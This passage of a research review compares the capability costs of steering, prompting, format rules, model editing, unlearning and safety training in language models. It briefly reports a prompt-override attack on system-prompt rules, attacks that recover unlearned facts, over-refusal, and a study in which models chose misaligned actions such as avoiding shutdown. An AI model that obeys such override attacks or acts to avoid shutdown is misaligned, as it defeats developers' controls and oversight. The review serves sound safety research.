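Anthropic measured shifts in which option the model chose on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues needed the model to refuse requests written to get around its training, and in their early experiments the text of its answers mostly began to change only at clamps above 10. By then, capability was already falling. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a different refusal feature, and the results include both a cheap range and a collapse:

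| Clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |

At a clamp of 1.5, the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 13 points, and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell only a little. Doubling the clamp added another nine points but left the model almost unable to solve the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. MMLU scores declined steadily, so the collapse would not have been visible from MMLU alone. Anthropic measured capability only with multiple-choice questions, so its sweet spot might have been narrower on a test like GSM8K.

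The size of the SAE may matter too. Anthropic's SAE had roughly 1,400 times as many features as the one for Phi-3 Mini, and each feature in a small SAE has to cover more. Both teams suggested that larger SAEs might allow more precise steering, but neither varied the size, and the two studies used different models and tests.

### Features compared with averaged vectors

Neither study tested the original hope that a feature would reduce capability less than an averaged vector with the same effect. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) came closer. It steered Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B for safety at two layers each, using averaged vectors as well as features from two common types of SAE. In each setting, the methods raised safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by similar amounts. For example, the score for Qwen3 at layer 18 rose from 17.0 to between 78 and 82 with every method.

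Steering with a feature from either common type of SAE lowered MMLU by an average of 2.8 points across the four settings, compared with 1.3 for the averaged vector. The feature lowered the score more in all four. The differences are modest and the paper gives no error bars for them, but researchers had hoped for the opposite result.

Zhu and colleagues think the problem is that ordinary SAEs don't allow negative values. Many concepts have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each end, while an averaged vector runs from one end to the other. So they trained an SAE that keeps the largest values whether positive or negative, which lets one feature cover both ends. Steering with its features lowered MMLU scores by 1.1 points on average, about the same as steering with the averaged vector. Its lead was never more than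 0.3 points, and the two tied in one setting, though Zhu and colleagues describe their method as consistently better at preserving general ability.

A fairer test might use better-chosen features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that a new way of labelling features made SAE steering about as effective as LoRA fine-tuning, far better than earlier results had suggested. That is evidence of better control, but it doesn't show that the steering reduces capability any less.

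Steering with features that seem relevant to a task may not help the model perform it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with three features that had ranked highest on a set of reasoning problems. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. On problems from a mathematics competition, two of the features lowered accuracy and the third made no difference. The experiment was small and tested only one steering strength, and weaker steering might have done less harm.

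### Predicting side effects before steering

If some features are cleaner than others, it would help to identify them without steering the model with thousands of features and testing it each time. Duan (2026) tried to do this in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, using 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B.

Duan first added each feature's direction at the last token of many passages and measured the feature's stability and collateral. Stability was how consistently the feature changed the scores of possible next tokens across passages. Collateral was how many SAE features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the feature's effect on the output. Duan then tried to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, including how close the feature's direction is to those of other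 features, how often the feature is active, which features are active alongside it, and how directly it affects the output.

The rank correlation between prediction and measurement for the number of later features disturbed was between 0.38 and 0.63, depending on the model (1 would be a perfect ranking). Duan then used the predictions to choose among features that had been left out of the fitting, and tested the chosen features on new text. In Llama, features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral than those predicted to be messy, but were no more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable but didn't have significantly less collateral. They did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

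The most useful predictor also changed from model to model, so a developer would have to refit the method for each new model and SAE. Duan counted changes in other features but ran no capability benchmarks, so it is still unknown whether steering with a feature that changes few others also preserves scores on tests such as MMLU or GSM8K.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predicted how strongly a feature needs to be steered. They steered refusal-related features in several models and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten points. In one Gemma model, this strength ranged from 2 to 10 among the features that reached the target, so a single strength would be too weak for some and excessive for others. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the best case but only about −0.2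 to −0.3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours. In the 9B Gemma model, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed towards refusal 3.4 times as strongly as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. If this explanation is right, some features may be easy to steer because they are not isolated concepts, and a feature that needs little strength could still have wide side effects. Duan's results for GPT-2 are consistent with this, since steering features in crowded regions had more side effects. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work.

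Predictions of a feature's effect also get worse as steering gets stronger. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared several ways of ranking features with the measured effects of changing them. Gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a very small change in a feature, gave the best predictions. They worked almost perfectly for picking the most effective feature at low strengths, but less well at high ones, because the effect of a large change is not proportional to that of a small one. Gradients are therefore likely to be least reliable at the strengths where the largest capability losses occur.

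## Do written instructions control a model more cheaply?

Anyone who wants a chat model to mention yoga can ask it to. Prompting requires no training data or access to hidden states, so steering, which intervenes on those states, is only worthwhile if it works better. For topics and styles, prompts have mostly given good control with less damage than steering, though since 2025 some trained steering methods have outperformed them on particular tests. Prompts can also reduce a model's capabilities substantially when they ask for caution or a strict output format.

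### Ten topics and 210 open-ended prompts

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with steering vectors, SAE features and three other ways of changing hidden states. One of these used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell text about a topic from other text. The direction it learns can serve as a steering vector.

Another method was the logit lens, which turns a hidden state from a middle layer into token scores using the matrix the model normally applies only after the last layer. To steer, the researchers raised the score of a token such as "yoga" above all the others and converted the scores back into a hidden state. The last method, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for the layer.

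They steered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards ten topics: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. Their 210 prompts were open enough to allow any of these topics, for example by asking for a favourite dad joke. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B graded coherence based on grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its grades correlated with those of human readers at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

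Every method did worse than written instructions on the three models that can follow them. The fourth model, GPT-2 small, can't. The two lenses came closest, with success rates of about 50% and 60% while coherence stayed within one point of the unsteered average. Steering Gemma with an SAE feature produced the answer that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. With a very strong steering vector, the same model repeated the word "initially" over and over.

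Bhalla and colleagues chose easy conditions to see how well the methods could do at best. Counting a single word also suits the lenses, which work by promoting that word. So the researchers tried three harder targets in two of the models: religious speech, gendered language and answering in French. Prompting still generally did best, especially for French, which the logit lens couldn't attempt.

They also tried perplexity as a measure of damage and found it misleading, because text that repeats one word over and over is easy to predict and so can have a low perplexity.

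### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the trainable methods learned from these. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt about the concept, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

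They tested each concept on ten ordinary requests, using five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result. A model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three grades is zero, the score is zero. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, and so does gibberish about the concept. A low score can therefore mean that a method barely controls the model, damages it, or both.

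| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to the prompt's hidden states) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Averaged steering vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead came from the 9B model, where it scored 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. On the 2B model, both scored about 0.7. Increasing the strength of any of the steering methods made the answers less relevant.

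*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the concepts in *AxBench*, which are taken from SAE features, are often very narrow, and that its test requests are a general sample rather than questions designed for each concept. The better feature labels in *Steering LLMs?* raised the scores of both prompting and SAE steering, but prompting stayed ahead. The same paper suggests that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a research tool, but a developer choosing between methods has no reason to ignore that training.

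### Has steering caught up?

Better training has closed much of the gap between steering and prompting. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions to make an answer containing the concept more likely than the ordinary answer to the same request. On the 2B model, their best result at layer 20 was 0.805, against 0.731 for prompting. But prompting still scored higher on larger models, with 1.075 against 0.892 on the 9B model and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma 3 27B.

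Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a prompt does to hidden states. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, then fed the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally hard. So they trained an intervention that varies its own strength:

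h′ = h + k·λ(h)·v

Here λ(h) is a non-negative number that a small trained component computes from each hidden state. Applied at every layer, the method scored 1.120 on *AxBench* with the 9B model, against 1.075 for prompting. With the 2B model it scored 0.871 against 0.731, though its answers were noticeably less relevant than the prompted ones. At the same level of coherence, it also beat prompting at producing traits such as sycophancy, by 12 points out of 100 in a Qwen model but by only about one point in two Llama models.

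Whether prompting works better than steering can depend on what is being controlled. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was still the strongest method for *AxBench* topics, but a new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

These comparisons look at few side effects. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven of them, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting method without also doing more damage. Their results for English requests on Gemma 2 2B show how the options differ, with each column on a scale of 0 to 2:

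| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Averaged steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

On these measures, the averaged vector is worse than the tailored prompt in every respect. Heyman and Vandeputte's method gives more control than the tailored prompt but reduces relevance more, and a developer who needs that much control may accept the loss. The wording of a prompt also matters a great deal. The fixed prompt gave less control than the tailored one and reduced relevance by almost three times as much.

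### Why asking for caution can cost more

In Stickland and colleagues' experiments, a cautious system prompt lowered Llama 2's MT-Bench score by more than the strongest steering did. The studies above mostly asked for something a model can add to a good answer, such as a mention of yoga in an explanation of how to bake bread, whereas a refusal replaces the answer. This difference may be why their results seem to contradict this one.

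Refusals alone could account for a loss of this size. If each refusal gets the lowest grade, 1, and all other answers keep the original average of 6.53, the model would have to refuse 54% of the questions to average 3.54, the score with the stricter of the two cautious prompts.

How much a system prompt appears to harm a model also depends on the test. O'Brien and colleagues' system prompt barely changed Phi-3 Mini's scores on MMLU and GSM8K, but it tripled the share of safe requests the model refused.

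Llama 2 was also unusually prone to refusing harmless requests, as its XSTest results show. The stricter prompt warned it about a suspicious instruction, but the MT-Bench questions were not suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues gave a less cautious model a milder instruction to behave responsibly. The two studies used different models, wording and tests, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

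Steering with O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature caused far more over-refusal than their prompt did, so none of this makes steering the better way to make a model cautious. Pushing a model towards refusal by any method causes over-refusal. A fair comparison would set each method to block the same share of harmful requests, then count the harmless ones it refuses.

### Instructions about format

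Developers often need answers that other software can read, so they ask for a format such as JSON, in which each piece of information sits in a labelled field. This is also a form of control, and it can interfere with reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave models the same problems with and without format rules, and averaged the results over nine versions of the prompt. On GSM8K, the cost of asking for JSON varied enormously:

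| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, set fields | JSON answers that software couldn't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

The researchers conclude that unreadable answers are not the main reason for the losses. This is clearly right for GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points while writing almost perfect JSON. It is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku, whose 63-point loss is close to its percentage of unreadable answers. Asking a model to repair broken JSON recovered some of the lost accuracy, so syntax errors caused part of the apparent damage to reasoning.

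The order of the fields can matter even more. Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Its accuracy was 2%, compared with 57% in free text.

Format rules sometimes improved results. When Gemini had to choose among 49 possible diagnoses, its accuracy was 42% in free text and 85% in JSON mode. The researchers suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes. In most models, accuracy was almost unchanged when the model answered freely first and then converted its answer to the required format, but this added a second step.

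Later work has mostly traced the losses to how developers impose a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard maths problems. With long JSON instructions, accuracy was 34%, which was 26 points lower than with free reasoning. JSON mode lowered accuracy by nine points, which could be noise. Accuracy fell to 10% when the model had to submit its answer as a function call (a request for another program to run with the given values), and the model filled in those values without writing any reasoning first.

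JSON mode usually works by constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that this blocking shouldn't harm a model whose prompt already asks for the same format, since only invalid answers are ruled out. In its experiments, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when the prompts and formats matched, though reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely.

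One result is harder to reconcile with that argument. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) asked models to produce structured records such as orders and invoices. Constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a very large open model, from 92.5% to 35%. The task involves little reasoning, so a lack of room to think is unlikely to explain the drop.

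Small models may have particular trouble when they do need to reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that keeping track of a format takes up a larger share of a model's abilities when it has fewer than three billion parameters. An incorrect answer in valid JSON is the greater danger, because the software that receives it has no sign that anything is wrong.

### What prompts can't do

Prompts don't have an adjustable strength, as steering vectors do. A developer can ask a model to be "slightly" more formal, but can't expect a request for 10% more formality to produce that amount.

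Users can also tell a model to ignore its prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this on Gemma models, using 20 rules of the kind developers put in system prompts. Under this attack, prompting scored 0.275 out of 2 on the 27B model, while a trained steering vector scored 0.734. The attack worked better on larger models, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Without the attack, prompting was better than steering at keeping a concept out of the answers.

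Developers can combine prompting with steering, which worked best for Braun and colleagues' summaries. Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding steering to a prompt also helped models follow format instructions, such as dividing an answer into three sections. With a single-layer version of their method, Gemma 2 9B followed 93% of these instructions, up from 86%, with almost no change in coherence. Mistral 7B improved more, from 62% to 86%, but its coherence fell by six points on a 100-point scale.

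## What do methods that change a model's weights cost?

A change to a model's weights stays in place whatever the user types, whereas a prompt works only while the model follows it and a steering vector only while someone adds it. Developers therefore rely on weight changes for behaviour that a product must have. The effect on the model's capabilities varies enormously. Correcting a single fact has left a working model producing gibberish, while training on human preferences has improved large models on most benchmarks.

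### Editing single facts

Model editing tries to correct a fact without retraining the model. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, president, Joe Biden), and want the model to complete "The president of the United States is" with the new name. Most methods change the feed-forward part of one or more layers, on the theory that it works as a memory: a pattern for the subject goes in, and information about the subject comes out. The method computes an update ΔW and adds it to the matrix of weights W:

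W′ = W + ΔW

ROME, one of the best-known methods, changes a single layer so that it gives the new answer for that subject. MEMIT spreads the update over several layers and can insert many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into an edit. KN identifies individual neurons that seem to express the fact and changes them.

Researchers used to check whether an edited model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when they rephrased the question, and whether its answers to a sample of unrelated questions stayed the same. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, added eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including GSM8K, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. They applied the four methods to GPT-2 XL and the 7B versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2.

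A single KN edit reduced the scores on all eight tasks almost to zero, although it changed less than 1% of the weights. Guessing would score about 50% on the tasks that have only two possible answers, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers. ROME did less damage per edit, but scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as the researchers made more edits. With MEND and MEMIT, scores mostly fell as the researchers inserted more facts at once.

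Gu and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the edit fits the new fact so closely that it disturbs everything else the weights do. They cite the size of the changes as evidence. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original value. After 15 edits, 52.2% of the weights had changed by more than that amount.

The proposed remedy, RECT, divides each weight's change by the weight's original value, keeps the changes with the largest ratios (the top 40% worked well) and discards the rest. Suppose five weights are 2, 0.1, 1, 0.5 and 4, and an edit would change them by 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratios are 0.05, 0.5, 0.02, 0.4 and 0.05, so RECT changes only the second and fourth weights. The edit would change the fourth and fifth weights by the same amount, but RECT drops the change to the fifth because 0.2 is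 small compared with 4.

With RECT, which keeps only the largest relative changes to the weights, edited models retained over 94% of their success at giving the new facts and did better on most of the unrelated tasks than models with the full update. The more of the update the researchers removed, the better general abilities survived, so the benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights. Choosing the largest relative changes mainly preserves the edit, and it did so better than keeping a random 40%.

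These results support the claim that edits change the weights too much. They are weaker evidence of overfitting, because the researchers measured how far the weights moved, not what the model had learned. RECT also helped little with sentiment analysis, and Gu and colleagues left open whether it would keep working over many more edits.

### When one edit destroys a model

A month later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, reported that ROME usually does little harm, but that a single edit occasionally leaves a model unusable. When they used it to insert the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, the model could no longer write coherent text.

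They then made thousands of edits to each of three models, starting from the original weights every time, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, which is under 1% of the edits. In the worst Llama 2 case, accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, fell from 57% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 0.1%.

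In the dangerous edits to the two GPT models, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the sentence, as in an edit that moved "Arthur" from Illinois to California. In Llama 2, it was often a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." The researchers did not explain why edits to these subjects are dangerous, but they found much larger weight changes in one collapsed model than in a stable one.

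Earlier studies missed these cases partly because they reported averages, and partly because the usual check on unrelated questions is unreliable. When Yang, Sun and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft, the model passed that check, but its perplexity rose to 6,275 and it scored 55% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. An edit that placed Vanderbilt University in Toronto failed the check but left perplexity and the PIQA score almost unchanged.

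Perplexity was a better warning sign. Higher perplexity correlated with lower scores on every task the researchers tried, across models they had damaged to different degrees. Measuring perplexity on fifty sentences was enough to identify the collapsed models, so a developer could run the test after each edit.

The researchers also made 107 edits in a row, using either the facts that had caused collapses or ordinary ones. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

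| Edits | Perplexity | MMLU (four subjects) | Open-ended factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| MEND, ordinary facts | 44,600 | 25.6% | 0% |
| ROME, hard facts | 119 billion | 25.4% | 0% |

Editing ordinary facts with ROME did little harm to the model, but editing hard ones ruined its capabilities. Yang, Sun and colleagues report that MEMIT also preserved the model's capabilities on ordinary facts, but the model lost nearly all its ability to answer open-ended factual questions. Its perplexity stayed far below 1,000, so a perplexity threshold set to catch collapses can miss a serious partial loss.

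### Thousands of edits

Editing had improved considerably by October 2025. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) inserted 15,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. They treated each row of a weight matrix as a vector and measured how evenly the vectors' directions were spread. During long runs of edits, sharp changes in this measure coincided with editing failures.

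SPHERE finds the directions in which the original weight rows are strongest and removes or weakens the part of each update that lies along them, so the update acts mostly in directions that the original weights use little. For example, if the strongest direction were (1, 0), an update of (0.3, 0.2) would become (0, 0.2) at full suppression. The extra step took 3% to 7% of the editing time.

After 15,000 edits, the model edited with SPHERE still matched the original on four tests of general ability, including GSM8K. Models edited with the earlier methods scored close to zero. RECT also failed to make the edits themselves at this scale, as its model gave the new answer for fewer than 1% of the edited facts.

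SPHERE's edits did not always last. The edited model gave the new answer 90% of the time on one set of facts, but only 53% of the time on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. Its accuracy on facts closely related to the CounterFact edits fell from 18% to 5%, a loss that did not show up in its normal scores on general tests. With Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers stopped at 5,000 edits because more caused severe collapse with every method.

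### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model, such as private details, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons, without retraining it from scratch. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to make the correct answers less likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is more selective. It trains the model so that its hidden states are disrupted on text about the unwanted topic but stay close to the original model's on ordinary text.

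Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models in August 2026. They measured forgetting as

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A model whose accuracy on the removed facts fell from 80% to 20% would score 75%. The researchers also asked indirect questions. If a model has really forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, it should not be able to name the continent where he held citizenship. They measured capability by dividing each model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by the original model's score.

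PALU, a method that makes the model uncertain about the first tokens of an answer, reached a forget quality of 93.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but the model kept only 49.9% of its reasoning score. With another method, RMU, the model kept 99.2% of its reasoning score, but RMU largely failed to remove the facts. Its forget quality on direct questions was 22%, and one attack recovered about three quarters of the answers that the model had seemed to forget.

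PALU's reported forget quality of 93.0% needs some caution. In the paper's breakdown by type of question, the figures for the same model range from −26.0% to 80.6%, so they can't average 93.0%. (A negative figure means that the model answered more of those questions correctly after unlearning.) RMU's results were uneven too. Its forget quality was above 80% on three of the six kinds of indirect question but only 7% on another. The comparison is good evidence that PALU damaged reasoning and RMU didn't, but it doesn't show that PALU achieved nearly complete forgetting in return.

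Developers often round a model's weights to a lower precision to make it cheaper to run, and this rounding plausibly explains why gentle unlearning often fails. An unlearning method has to keep its weight changes small to spare the model's other abilities, but rounding removes changes smaller than its steps. After gradient ascent on Llama, rounding brought back 86% of the forgotten answers to direct questions.

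Lin, Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (October 2026). They took models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and tried to remove the facts about 5% of those authors. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A good method would lower the scores for the targeted authors and leave the other scores unchanged.

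| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, forgotten | Llama 3.1 8B, retained | Qwen3 8B, forgotten | Qwen3 8B, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |

Gradient difference, KL minimisation and negative preference optimisation all train the model away from the answers it should forget. Gradient difference also trains it on correct answers about other authors, while KL minimisation keeps its predictions about those authors close to the original model's. Negative preference optimisation uses the unwanted answers as the rejected answers in preference training.

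In both models, the method that removed the most also did the most damage to the retained facts. But in Qwen3, gradient difference removed slightly more than negative preference optimisation, yet lost seven fewer points on the retained authors. Since the retained questions closely resemble the forgotten ones, these losses show poor specificity and are weaker evidence of damage to abilities such as arithmetic.

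An agent's other components can hide such a loss. When Lin and colleagues gave the unlearned models a store of notes to consult, the average score on retained authors rose from 34.9 to 56.8, higher than either original model had scored without notes. Scores on forgotten authors often rose too, and the researchers interpret this as restored access to the removed facts. But as they describe the setup, the notes held no records of those authors, so some of the rise may come from answers that only share more words with the correct ones.

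### The alignment tax

Before most of these methods existed, researchers worried that alignment imposes a "tax", leaving an aligned model weaker than a raw one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) discuss this concern in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They first tested it with a prompt, writing 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these conversations before each problem and tested models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

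On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models considerably worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. The researchers suggest that the prompt confused the small models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

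They also moved the effect of the prompt into the weights, a technique they call context distillation. They trained a model without the prompt to predict the same next tokens as the original model did with it. This also slightly lowered the model's score on LAMBADA.

The following year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger change to the weights in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In this kind of training, people choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to write answers that the second model rates highly. Most developers of chat assistants later used some version of this method.

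Small models again lost accuracy across a wide range of tests, which the researchers call a severe tax. The 13B and 52B models improved on average when they answered without worked examples, and did about as well as before with them. This suggests that part of the gain came from understanding the task, which examples also make clear. Bai and colleagues warn that anyone who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

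### Safety training and reasoning

Researchers returned to the question in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary Qwen chat model, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers.

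They compared two sets of answers, DirectRefusal and a sample of SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal answer has the same short line of thought followed by a refusal. The SafeChain answers come from another reasoning model and include long reasoning before the response. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 dangerous questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
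|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer dangerous questions. Ten minutes of training with DirectRefusal on eight graphics processors almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score by 31 points. This more than erased the gains from reasoning training, leaving the model with a lower score than the chat model it came from.

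SafeChain lowered average accuracy by seven points and halved the harmful score. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because nearly half of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Accuracy there fell by ten points, or three problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, it fell by four points.

The SafeChain paper had reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues saw losses on all three. They also tested two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model, and DirectRefusal lowered each one's GPQA score by about 15 points. They did not measure over-refusal, so the harmful score of 0.8% may overstate the benefit.

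*SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. If performance stays level or rises, there is no tax. This definition makes the choice of starting model explicit. Bai and colleagues started from raw models, which had a great deal to gain from learning how to answer questions, whereas Huang and colleagues started from models that other researchers had just trained to do well on this kind of test.

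### Adding good examples before safety training

Developers can also try to influence behaviour earlier, while a model is still learning to predict text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to expect bad behaviour from AI systems because so much writing describes it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

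The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. A model told that it was an AI assistant chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the synthetic documents and 9% with them. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the 45% rate only to 31%.

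The difference remained after ordinary chat and safety training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the standard model chose it 34% of the time. The models were choosing between two written options, though, and models this small can't carry out the long tasks in which misaligned behaviour would do harm.

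Tice and colleagues then measured capability on seven benchmarks. They tried adding the documents throughout training, only in the last tenth or so, or in a short extra stage that made up the final 1%. Four of the tests and the overall average show how the cost varied:

| Synthetic documents | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% | 49% |
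| Throughout training | 51% | 74% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Last tenth | 47% | 83% | 37% | 58% | 47% |
| Final 1% | 47% | 83% | 36% | 63% | 47% |

The researchers call the average loss of two to four points a minimal "safety tax", but some individual losses were much larger. On PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, the model that saw the documents throughout training lost 11 of its 16 points above chance. The researchers describe MMLU scores as largely unaffected, but they fell by six points when the documents were added late.

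Some of these differences in scores could be due to chance. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, too many for the researchers to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary between identical ones. The model trained without most discussion of AI scored five points below the standard one on a test of spelling and characters, which has no obvious connection to the removed text. The researchers also point out that others had tuned the original mix of training text on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might lower the scores.

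Adding the documents only in the final stage was nearly as effective as including them throughout. After chat training, the model with late documents chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating most of its training.

### What decides whether training has a cost

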